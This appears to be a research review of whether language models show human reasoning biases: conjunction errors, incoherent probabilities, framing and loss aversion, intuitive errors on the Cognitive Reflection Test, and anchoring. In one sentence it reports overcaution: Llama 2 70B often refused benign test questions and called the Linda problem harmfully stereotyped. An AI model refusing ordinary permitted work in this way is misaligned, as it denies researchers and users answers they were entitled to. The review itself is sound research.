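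Before the test question, the researchers showed the models a solved version of the Linda problem. When they changed the woman's name in this example to "Bob" and kept the logic the same, every model did worse on the new questions. This effect was less human, since a person who had never heard of Linda would presumably learn just as much from the example about Bob. The models had probably learned to associate the name Linda with a particular answer or way of answering, which would fit the surface-resemblance explanation.

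The same models therefore showed a human-like sensitivity to fitting details and a non-human sensitivity to a famous name. All nine date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

### Twelve tasks, ten attempts each

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included the Linda problem, in its classic wording, among their twelve tasks. Other tasks included the card task, the Monty Hall game and a question about whether a large or a small hospital is more likely to have a month in which over 60% of births are boys. The small hospital is more likely to, because small samples vary more. Three tasks also had a version that people find easier. Each model made 120 attempts in total.

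| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Human-like errors | Other errors | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 66 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 43 | 28 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 5 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 23 | 20 | 73 | 1 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) were human-like. Most of the others were mistakes in arithmetic or logic that people do not typically make on these tasks. Some correct answers were also uninformative, since Llama 2 7B gave sound reasoning for only three of its 26. Llama 2 70B often refused to answer, and one of its replies included an objection that the Linda problem contained harmful gender stereotypes.

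The easier versions generally did not help the models, except on a question about an HIV test, where every model outside the Llama 2 family improved. The standard version says that 0.01% of people have the virus, that the test always detects it, and that 0.01% of uninfected people test positive. The easier version describes 10,000 people, of whom one is infected and tests positive, while one of the other 9,999 also tests positive. A person with a positive result therefore has a one in two chance of being infected. Gigerenzer recommends this kind of frequency wording, and it seems to have helped models as well as people.

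Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi were most struck that the same model could answer a question correctly in one attempt and illogically in the next. They call this inconsistency an additional form of irrationality and a clear difference from people. The comparison is uneven, though, because psychologists usually ask each person a question only once. People also often give different answers when they judge the same probability twice.

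### Probabilities without a textbook answer

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used questions that have no famous answers, such as how likely it is that a random day in England in 2025 will be cold and rainy, or that Greece will have left the European Union by 2025. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, A and B. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of each without the other.

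The researchers didn't need to know the true probabilities, because the axioms require some combinations of the answers to equal zero. These are three such combinations:

| Combination that should equal 0 | Added terms minus subtracted terms | Result if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 |

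People's results are, on average, close to zero for combinations like the one in the first row, above zero for those like the second, and about twice as high for those like the third. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

When Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times, the models' answers varied most for events they gave probabilities near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%. People's answers vary in the same way.

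The last column of the table shows that a simple strategy can produce this pattern. Answering 0.5 to everything would do so, as would any habit of moving answers towards the middle. The researchers suggest that the similarity comes from training on next-word prediction, because all four models were trained this way. But all four also learned from human text, so they may have copied how people express uncertainty. Their later training might also have taught them to avoid extreme answers.

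### Estimating from a few examples

The sampling account, which Zhu developed with Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, explains why people's estimates move towards the middle. To judge how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, a person imagines some women like her and counts how many are bank tellers. Suppose the person imagines N women, and x of them are bank tellers. The raw share, x/N, is unreliable when N is small. Nobody should conclude that an event is impossible because it did not occur in three examples. So the person adds b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures, which gives (x + b)/(N + 2b). If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

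(N·p + b) / (N + 2b)

With b = 1, this is the best estimate from a small sample if all probabilities were equally likely beforehand, in the sense that it minimises the average squared error. As N grows, the estimate approaches p.

Suppose that the probability of "bank teller" is 0.10 and that of "feminist bank teller" is 0.08. People find it harder to imagine examples with two features, so they might imagine ten women for the first judgement but only three for the second. The average estimates are then

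- bank teller: (10 × 0.10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.17
- feminist bank teller: (3 × 0.08 + 1) / (3 + 2) ≈ 0.25

The conjunction gets the higher number even though the examples come from probabilities that obey the conjunction rule, so the person does not need to believe that feminist bank tellers outnumber bank tellers. In this illustration, the conjunction would get the higher number in about 79% of pairs of judgements, not far from Tversky and Kahneman's 85%. If the person imagined ten women each time, the figure would fall to about 28%.

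The sampling account works only if people use a smaller sample for the conjunction, and it has trouble explaining why it matters whether the added detail fits the description. If an irrelevant detail lowers the probability of the conjunction from 0.08 to 0.02, the average estimate falls only from 0.25 to 0.21. This is still above the average estimate of 0.17 for the single statement, so replacing a fitting detail with an irrelevant one, like Kai's ukulele, should barely reduce the number of mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation accounts for such details more easily. The sampling account could explain them if the description brought fitting examples to mind more often than they occur, but then the samples would be biased as well as small.

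The same formula also describes a person who misreads imagined examples instead of estimating cautiously. If they misread each example with probability d, their average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 1/12, this equals the sampling estimate for ten examples. Zhu and Griffiths say that the models' answers do not clearly distinguish the two theories.

### Making the best of limited resources

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths describe a general approach to such errors. They ask which way of thinking gives the best results, taking into account the time and memory each one uses. A perfect calculation is not the best choice if it takes too long or requires more memory than people have.

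The number of imagined examples provides a simple case. The average squared error of a share from N examples is at most 1/(4N). If each example costs c, in the same units as the error, the person should choose N to minimise

1/(4N) + cN

The best number of examples is N = 1/(2√c), which is ten when c = 0.0025. If examples with two features take ten times as much effort to imagine, the best number is about three. These values of c are invented to match the earlier illustration, but they show how sensibly limiting effort could produce the conjunction fallacy. The two estimates together still violate the probability axioms, and whether to call that irrational depends on which standard we choose, as with the card task.

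This is the fullest form of the shared-constraints explanation, in which the errors come from shortcuts that are worth taking when exact answers are too hard to compute. It applies to language models only if something in them corresponds to the small number of examples.

Zhu and Griffiths offer a partial answer. Under some assumptions, a system that predicts the next word well behaves as if it were inferring a hidden quantity from the text and combining the result with prior expectations. If the text asks for a probability, the hidden quantity is the probability of the event, and the prior expectations could move the answer towards the middle. The argument assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which they admit may not strictly hold for words. The argument provides a counterpart to b but no clear counterpart to N.

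The amount of relevant training text is one candidate for N. A model has probably read about many more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers, and a learner with fewer examples should rely more on its prior expectations. But a network doesn't keep a separate count for each kind of person, and it can combine what it has learned about banks with what it has learned about feminists. Researchers could train small models on artificial text to test whether rare combinations produce more incoherence when the true probabilities stay the same.

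Computation is another candidate. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, and a reasoning model can do more by writing more. If written steps worked like extra examples, longer reasoning would make probabilities more consistent. (The inability of standard networks to look ahead in a text is a different limit, and may matter more for anchoring.)

### Coherence in the models of 2026

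Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on whether their probabilities fit together when they have to infer a hidden fact. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The reader has to judge from a newspaper's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probabilities satisfy

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

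0.307 ≈ 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent gaps.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
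|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. It comes from only 83 cases and is imprecise.)

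The answers of the two most coherent models deviated from coherence by less than two percentage points on average. This fits the convergence explanation, although the shared constraints explanation also predicts that errors will shrink as limits loosen. When different wordings of the same question led a model to write more or less, the longer reasoning was not visibly more or less coherent. Potash did not control the length of the reasoning, but this result counts against the idea that written steps work like extra examples.

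Some problems asked for the probability that several linked claims were all true. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give direct answers that were too high compared with their other answers, as would happen if they overestimated conjunctions. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers tended to be too low, with an average gap of −0.32 on the problems that described reliability in words such as "usually", so it does not share the typical human error.

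Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the errors come from each model's own training and not from a shared shortcut. The sampling account weakens this inference, because moving every answer towards the middle can produce gaps in both directions. Suppose that the plant closes with probability 0.9 if the newspaper is careful and 0.3 if it is careless, and that a model estimates everything from ten examples with b = 1. If the newspaper is careful with probability 0.8, the direct answer averages 0.73 and the implied one 0.71. If it is careful with probability 0.2, the averages are 0.43 and 0.46, so the gap reverses. Potash has released his data, so researchers could check whether the direction of the gaps varies across problems as the sampling account predicts.

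When the problems gave every number and required only a simple calculation, all seven models were nearly perfect. The large gaps appeared when the models had to turn words into probabilities or connect several claims.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

A model's stated probability might also poorly reflect the information it uses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on medical cases. The models estimated the probability of a condition in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or make no diagnosis.

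Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% probability but diagnoses only one of them. If patients like the diagnosed one turn out to have the condition more often, the decision contains information that the stated probability left out. The researchers found such extra information, though usually a modest amount, for all four models in all four medical settings. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

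*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more positive about the most capable models. A single underlying belief was enough to reconstruct their behaviour accurately across 16 prompts, and their stated probabilities measured that belief fairly well.

A model can act on a stable belief and still give incoherent probabilities. Yamin and colleagues also tested the same rule as Potash, comparing each model's probability for a condition with the average implied by its answers about patients with and without some further feature. The models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

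## Choices about money: preferences and beliefs

Decisions depend on what people want as well as on what they believe. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of choices that tests only what people want, because the questions state every probability. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Most people take the certain gain in the first choice but gamble in the second.

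| Gift | Option | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Even chance of winning $1,000 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |
| $1,000 | Win $500 for certain | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | Even chance of losing $1,000 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |
| $2,000 | Lose $500 for certain | $1,500 |

The two choices offer the same final sums. In expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it, utility u depends on a person's final wealth. If the person started with w, both gambles have an expected utility of ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000), and both certain options have a utility of u(w + 1,500). Whatever u is, someone who prefers the certain option in one case should therefore prefer it in the other.

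Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, holds that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, here the money they have just received. Each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. If a gain of x dollars is worth √x, the certain $500 is worth 22.4 and the gamble is worth ½ × √1,000 = 15.8, so the person takes the $500. For losses the values are negative, and the gamble's −15.8 is better than the certain loss's −22.4, so the person gambles.

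These choices conflict with expected utility only if the person prefers one option to the other. All four options have an average final gain of $1,500, so someone who cares only about averages is indifferent and could pick any of them. Changing the certain gain and the certain loss to $490 would rule out this explanation. Anyone who still took the certain gain and gambled on the loss would be choosing $1,490 over the gamble, and the gamble over $1,510.

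### Sixteen questions for twelve models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models the original pair, along with five other questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. The study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They tested three models from each of four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta). Each set included a large recent model (from 2023 or 2024), a smaller recent one and an older one.

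The researchers asked each model every question 100 times and sorted the answers into the usual three groups: rational, human-like and other. An answer counted as rational if it was consistent with expected utility, for preference questions, or with the rules of probability and logic, for belief questions. The table gives the percentage of human-like answers from the four large models on the preference questions.

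| Question | Typical human answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $1,000 and $2,000 gifts | Take the certain gain, gamble on the loss | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| An even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | Refuse | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| $5, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000; then the same with losses | Gamble on the gain, take the certain loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
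| A five-minute drive to save $5 on a calculator costing $15 or $125 | Drive only for the cheaper one | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $20 for drawing a named colour from an urn with a known or an unknown mix | Choose the known mix for either colour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow; $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | Take $100 today, but wait in the later case | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Newer and larger models tended to give more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku (the smaller recent model) to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models instead tended to be correct more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

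Across all four developers, the large recent models were about 27 percentage points more likely than the older models to give human-like answers to preference questions, and about 41 points more likely to give rational answers to belief questions. The comparison by size is less clear. Larger models were 33 points less likely to give rational answers to preference questions, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. One of the "smaller" models was GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published and which scored higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge.

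The thousands of responses also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Asking the same question 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but the trend in preferences depends on six questions, and a different six might have produced a different trend.

Some of the scoring was also debatable. Bini and colleagues counted a model as rational on the two gifts only if it took the certain option both times. They classified gambling both times as "other", although expected utility theory allows it for someone who likes risk.

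### Forecasts and stock charts

The belief questions included the Linda problem and the four-card task in nearly their classic wording. All four large models answered the Linda problem correctly every time. But the chatbots that recognised the Linda problem did badly on the problem about Mary, so the large models may have been recalling the Linda answer.

A forecasting experiment avoids this problem because its data were new. The models saw a chart of 40 numbers, each generated from the one before:

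next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The number ρ measures persistence. If ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 20. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.7 will forecast 35, expecting the high value to last longer than it does. People make this mistake, especially when the true persistence is low.

The researchers inferred each model's ρ from its forecasts. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true values when forecasting one step ahead, while the three smaller models overestimated persistence, as people do. The large models also overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling the large models the form of the equation made their one-step forecasts worse, though it makes no difference to people's.

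The five-step result may exaggerate the error. With ρ = 0.4, only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the current value's effect remains after five steps, so the best forecast from 50 is about 0.5. A forecast of 5 is off by only 4.5, much less than the typical random shock of 20 in this experiment, but it implies a persistence of (5/50)^(1/5) ≈ 0.63 rather than 0.4.

In another experiment, six models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. Earlier research found that people invest more when the eye-catching returns on a chart are high. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models' investments depended more on these returns, although the difference was not significant for GPT-4 on their main measure.

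People tend to invest more when eye-catching returns are high, but the smaller models invested slightly less. Adding up the published coefficients for the main measure gives a positive relation for Claude 3 Opus but a slightly negative one for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two were closer to people than the smaller models were, but they did not share the human tendency. The researchers treat this tendency as a preference, as the original study did. It could instead reflect a belief, if investors who notice the good days expect more of them.

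### Two untested conjectures

Bini and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models' choices more human-like because it rewards replies that people prefer. They also suggest that beliefs improve in larger models because these models have more data and computing power to identify statistical facts, but they tested neither idea.

All twelve models had gone through some preference training, so its presence alone cannot explain why newer models differ from older ones, though its amount or kind might. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer has released versions from several stages of training. It found no systematic change in the models' choices between gambles after preference training. That counts against the conjecture, though these models are small and the test used only three pairs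 of gambles.

A simpler explanation than the conjecture about beliefs is that the models may have learned their answers from published discussions of each problem. Textbooks that discuss the Linda problem explain why "bank teller" is correct, whereas discussions of the two gifts describe what most people choose and may present it as natural. A model that learned both discussions well could give the textbook answer about Linda and the human answer about the gifts. Both results would then reflect contamination, and the answer about the gifts would also be inherited from people. This explanation can't account for the forecasts, where the larger models did better on new data.

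Attempts to correct the models also suggest that written descriptions of biases can affect their answers. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only about 4 percentage points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. When the researchers instead added a summary of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes, the share of rational answers to the three most relevant questions fell by 29 points. A later experiment on loss aversion tests whether models can learn the bias from scientific papers in their training text.

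### Tastes and inconsistent choices

Perhaps preferences and beliefs diverge because they are held to different standards. Beliefs have to fit the evidence. For example, one of the ten belief questions describes Jack, a careful man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. In one version he comes from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and in the other from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Whatever the description reveals about Jack, the odds that he is an engineer should be (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.4 times as high in the version with more engineers, so an answer that ignores the difference is wrong.

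Nothing similar determines how much a person should mind losing $100. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that when goals conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract, because the right trade-off depends on preferences.

Consider the bet on winning $110 or losing $100. Suppose the value of wealth is its logarithm, a common assumption under which a dollar matters less the richer someone is. The person should accept if

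(w + 110)(w − 100) > w²

which is true only if w is more than $1,100. A poorer person can refuse without any irrationality, and the question says nothing about how rich the model should imagine itself to be.

But expected utility cannot justify every refusal. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who turns down such a bet at every level of wealth. The $110 they might win must be worth less to them than the $100 they might lose, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least 9% over a range of $210. After 100 such steps, or $21,000, a dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start, and nobody values money that way. A more likely explanation is that these people dislike losses in themselves, which a theory based only on final wealth leaves out.

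This dislike, called loss aversion, may still be a legitimate preference. A person who always gives losses twice the weight of gains is predictable and may know what they want. In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless include loss aversion in a test of rationality and score lower susceptibility to bias as more rational. They report that larger models are more rational overall. Bini and colleagues reach a different conclusion about preferences, so the overall result depends partly on which questions are scored and whether each has a right answer.

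Inconsistent choices are harder to defend than unusual tastes because other people can exploit them. In the $490 version of the two gifts, someone could offer to exchange a person's certain $1,510 for the gamble, describing the trade as a way to avoid a loss. They could then offer a certain $1,490 for the gamble, describing it as a gain. A person who accepts both offers ends up $20 poorer with nothing in return. Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster warn that a model with circular choices would let others extract money from the people it acts for.

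One reply is that losing $500 may feel different from winning $500, even if the final sums are equal, so the outcomes are not really the same. If feelings count as part of the outcome, the usual human choices can satisfy expected utility. But almost any choices can be made consistent in this way. To limit this, the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one of them. The question is then whether it is reasonable to care about having had $2,000 for a few moments.

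This defence is weaker when a language model chooses on someone's behalf, because the relevant tastes are then the client's. A model's own loss aversion does not help a client who wants to make as much money as possible.

In the question about urns, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 balls in an unknown mix. All four large models chose the known urn every time. Preferring it for both colours would be inconsistent, because anyone who thinks red is less likely from the unknown urn must think black is more likely. But the models had to pick an urn, and someone who considers both colours equally likely loses nothing by picking the known urn twice. As with the original gifts, the choices may therefore reflect indifference.

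Convergence can explain why models reason better about beliefs but don't settle on one set of tastes, since there may be no correct tastes to converge on. It does not explain why newer models shared people's specific inconsistencies on the gift and calculator questions. Inheritance explains those inconsistencies more easily, if the models' answers express real preferences.

### Money choices in newer models

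Ge and colleagues gave the same choices between gambles to 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 360 people in the United States. Each pair of gambles appeared once with gains and once with losses. The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

The choices of the leading developers' reasoning models correlated with this agent's at 0.86 or more, and gains and losses made little difference to them. The choices of conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with the agent's at below 0.5. These models reacted to gains and losses more strongly than people did, so even they were not especially human-like. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at above 0.42.

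The framing test differs from Kahneman and Tversky's, however, because its gain and loss versions lead to different final sums. The gain version offers $3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of $5,000, and the loss version offers a certain loss of $3,500 or an 80% chance of losing $5,000. A cautious person might take the certain option both times, which expected utility theory allows. Ge and colleagues would count this as inconsistent, because an agent who looks only at averages would gamble on the gain, which averages $4,000, and take the certain loss.

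The strongest clue about the cause is that open models trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved more like the imaginary agent than related conversational models did. They may be converging on good decision-making, or they may multiply payoffs by probabilities out of habit. Rabin's argument implies that both lead to nearly the same choices for small bets, but considering only the average payoff can be a poor way to decide when the sums would change someone's life. Whether longer deliberation removes framing effects is a separate question, and answering it requires varying the amount of thinking within the same model.

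Buchanan and Foster tested the consistency of choices more directly. In June 2026 they gave 12 models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and required an immediate one-letter answer. None of the models chose an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. Their rankings were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that chose A over B and B over C usually chose A over C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two OpenAI models scored a perfect 1 for transitivity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.86.

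The strength of the preferences was less stable. The researchers added a third investment that was clearly worse than one already on offer. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did for every model. Scores for this kind of stability ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The instability could change a model's choice only when the original investments were almost equally attractive.

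Jev, the system that failed the edited Linda problem, showed a similar gap between its choices and its stated probabilities. In a famous framing problem, the share of people who choose the certain option falls from 72% to 22% when the wording changes from gains to losses. Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev's share of certain choices fell only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. In a reworded scenario, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points, the reverse of the human effect. Jev also never chose to put more money into a failing project, though it gave investment a higher probability when money had already gone into the project.

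Other economists have tested whether any stable set of preferences could explain a model's choices from different budgets. For example, stable preferences don't easily explain why someone would buy tea when coffee is cheaper and coffee when tea is cheaper, if only the prices change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that models look rational on such tests in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also notes that no one had yet run the main tests directly on models trained with newer forms of preference training.

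A model could pass all of these tests and still fail on the two gifts, because the tests change a price or add an investment, while the two gifts describe the same sum in different ways. The version with $490 would be a better test for reasoning models, since neither indifference nor ordinary caution could justify the human pattern. Running it on each released stage of an open model would also show whether the pattern first appears in pretraining or only after training on people's ratings.

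## Quick answers, anchoring and longer deliberation

Whether deliberation reduces biases is an older question about people. Psychologists study it by giving participants less time to think or an extra task.

Many psychologists explain the results with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Intuition supplies an answer, and deliberation can correct it. *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) summarises evidence that time limits make certain predictable errors more common. For example, people who must judge syllogisms quickly rely more on whether the conclusion is believable. If a reasoning model's written steps work like deliberation in people, longer reasoning should weaken the model's biases.

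A well-known problem shows the difference between the two kinds of thinking. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05

The problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Unlike the four-card task, the problem has an undisputed answer.

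The division between fast and slow thinking may be less sharp than the theory implies. Prystawski and Goodman taught 162 people how five lights in a chain were connected. Each pair of neighbouring lights either always matched or always differed, so a person who knew the state of one light could work out any other, step by step. Half of the participants then had only five seconds for each question, and they made more errors on neighbouring and distant lights alike. If time pressure only prevented step-by-step reasoning, they should still have done well on the neighbouring lights they had practised, and guessed on the rest.

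The results fit a model in which hurried people take the same steps but make more mistakes. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability p. Two mistakes cancel out, because a light is either on or off, so the chance of a correct answer after n steps is

½ × [1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

If p is 0.1, accuracy falls from 90% after one step to 70% after four. If p is 0.25, it falls from 75% to 53%. But the task has no tempting wrong answer, so it can't show how people resist one.

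*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats deliberation as a learned habit of producing a long chain of thoughts, and rejects the idea of a separate deliberate system. If that is right, thinking longer removes a bias only when the thinker has learned steps that lead away from it.

### From intuitive errors to correct answers

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 150 new problems modelled on Frederick's test. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The researchers later extended the study to GPT-4. They also gave the problems to 455 people, each of whom answered three. The first three models in the table are versions of GPT-3, from smaller to larger.

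| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smaller models' correct answers were mostly accidental, because repeating the most frequent number in the question solves one of the three types of problem. In larger versions of GPT-3, intuitive errors replaced confused ones, as both the inheritance and one-process explanations predict. The intuitive errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT, as the convergence explanation predicts.

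ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, but this explains only part of its success, because its immediate answers had also improved. When the researchers told the models to give the shortest possible answer, GPT-4 was still correct 88% of the time and gave the intuitive answer only 10% of the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly.

Written reasoning also replaced many of the older model's intuitive, human-like errors with other errors. Telling davinci-003 to use algebra cut its intuitive errors from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%.

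Although the problems were new, Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training probably included enough similar ones for it to answer them without working them out. All the problems about two prices have the same solution, which is to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result. With 30 solved examples in the prompt, davinci-003's accuracy on these problems rose from 0% to about 78%.

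Results on their 50 questions with false assumptions are harder to explain this way, because no single formula solves them. One is where whales have their gills, though whales have no gills. GPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88% of these questions, davinci-003 in 18% and people in 26%.

Yax and colleagues (2024) also gave people and models new versions of Frederick's problems and the Linda problem, in the same format. Their summary, *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, describes a similar progression, from senseless answers in the oldest models to human-like errors in the next ones and better-than-human performance in ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the questions that people found hardest were not necessarily the hardest for the models. This mismatch counts against a shared procedure, unlike the link between human and model difficulty that Lampinen and colleagues found on syllogisms.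 When the team retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, their performance had changed, sometimes for the worse.

### Anchoring

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel marked with numbers in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate is called anchoring.

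A number is not always irrelevant, however. Suppose a person's own estimate is m, with a typical error of σ, and someone suggests the number a, which has a typical error of τ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

(τ² × m + σ² × a) / (τ² + σ²)

If the person's estimate is 40 with a typical error of 10, and the suggestion is 65 with a typical error of 20, they should answer 45. If their own typical error is also 20, they should answer 52.5. A less certain person should therefore move further towards a suggestion, but nobody should move towards a random number from a wheel.

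Models show a related pattern. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when confident and remained susceptible when unsure, whether or not they were accurate. Relying on anchors when unsure would be sensible if the anchors were informative. Numbers in ordinary text are usually relevant to the question that follows, so a model could learn to use them without reading any examples of human anchoring. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing how often the numbers in the training text are relevant.

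Anchoring in language models is unlikely to come only from memory of the classic experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six open models with alternative questions and anchors, and still found that answers mostly moved towards the anchor, though by very different amounts.

### Six biases at different levels of thinking

Kraishan's 2026 preprint tests directly whether more thinking reduces bias. The 30 short business scenarios cover six biases, with five scenarios for each. Every scenario has a control version and a version with the manipulation, such as an irrelevant number, and the model chooses a point on a scale with 7 or 11 options. The bias score is

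s = k × (average choice with the manipulation − average control choice) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor that should raise the answer moves the average from 5 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.16.

The study made 12,350 requests to seven models from four developers, collecting ten answers to each version at each setting. Reasoning models ran with limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens but used far fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 to 620 tokens when thinking was on, and GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version, where thinking was always on, averaged about 1,300 to 1,600. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model used rather than the limit.

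Reasoning models were not reliably less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Ignoring the direction of the shift, their bias scores were 0.031 larger on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = 0.157). The interval includes zero, but it makes the large reduction that dual-process theory predicts unlikely. No model's bias reliably shrank as the model used more tokens. The comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 are the best ones, because the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen are different models.

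Random variation also adds to the size of the score. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale typically vary by 1.5 points, two averages of ten answers will differ by about half a point even without a bias, which gives a score of 0.05. Reasoning that reduced bias but made answers more variable could therefore appear not to help. Scores that keep the direction of the difference avoid this problem, and they also showed no reliable difference.

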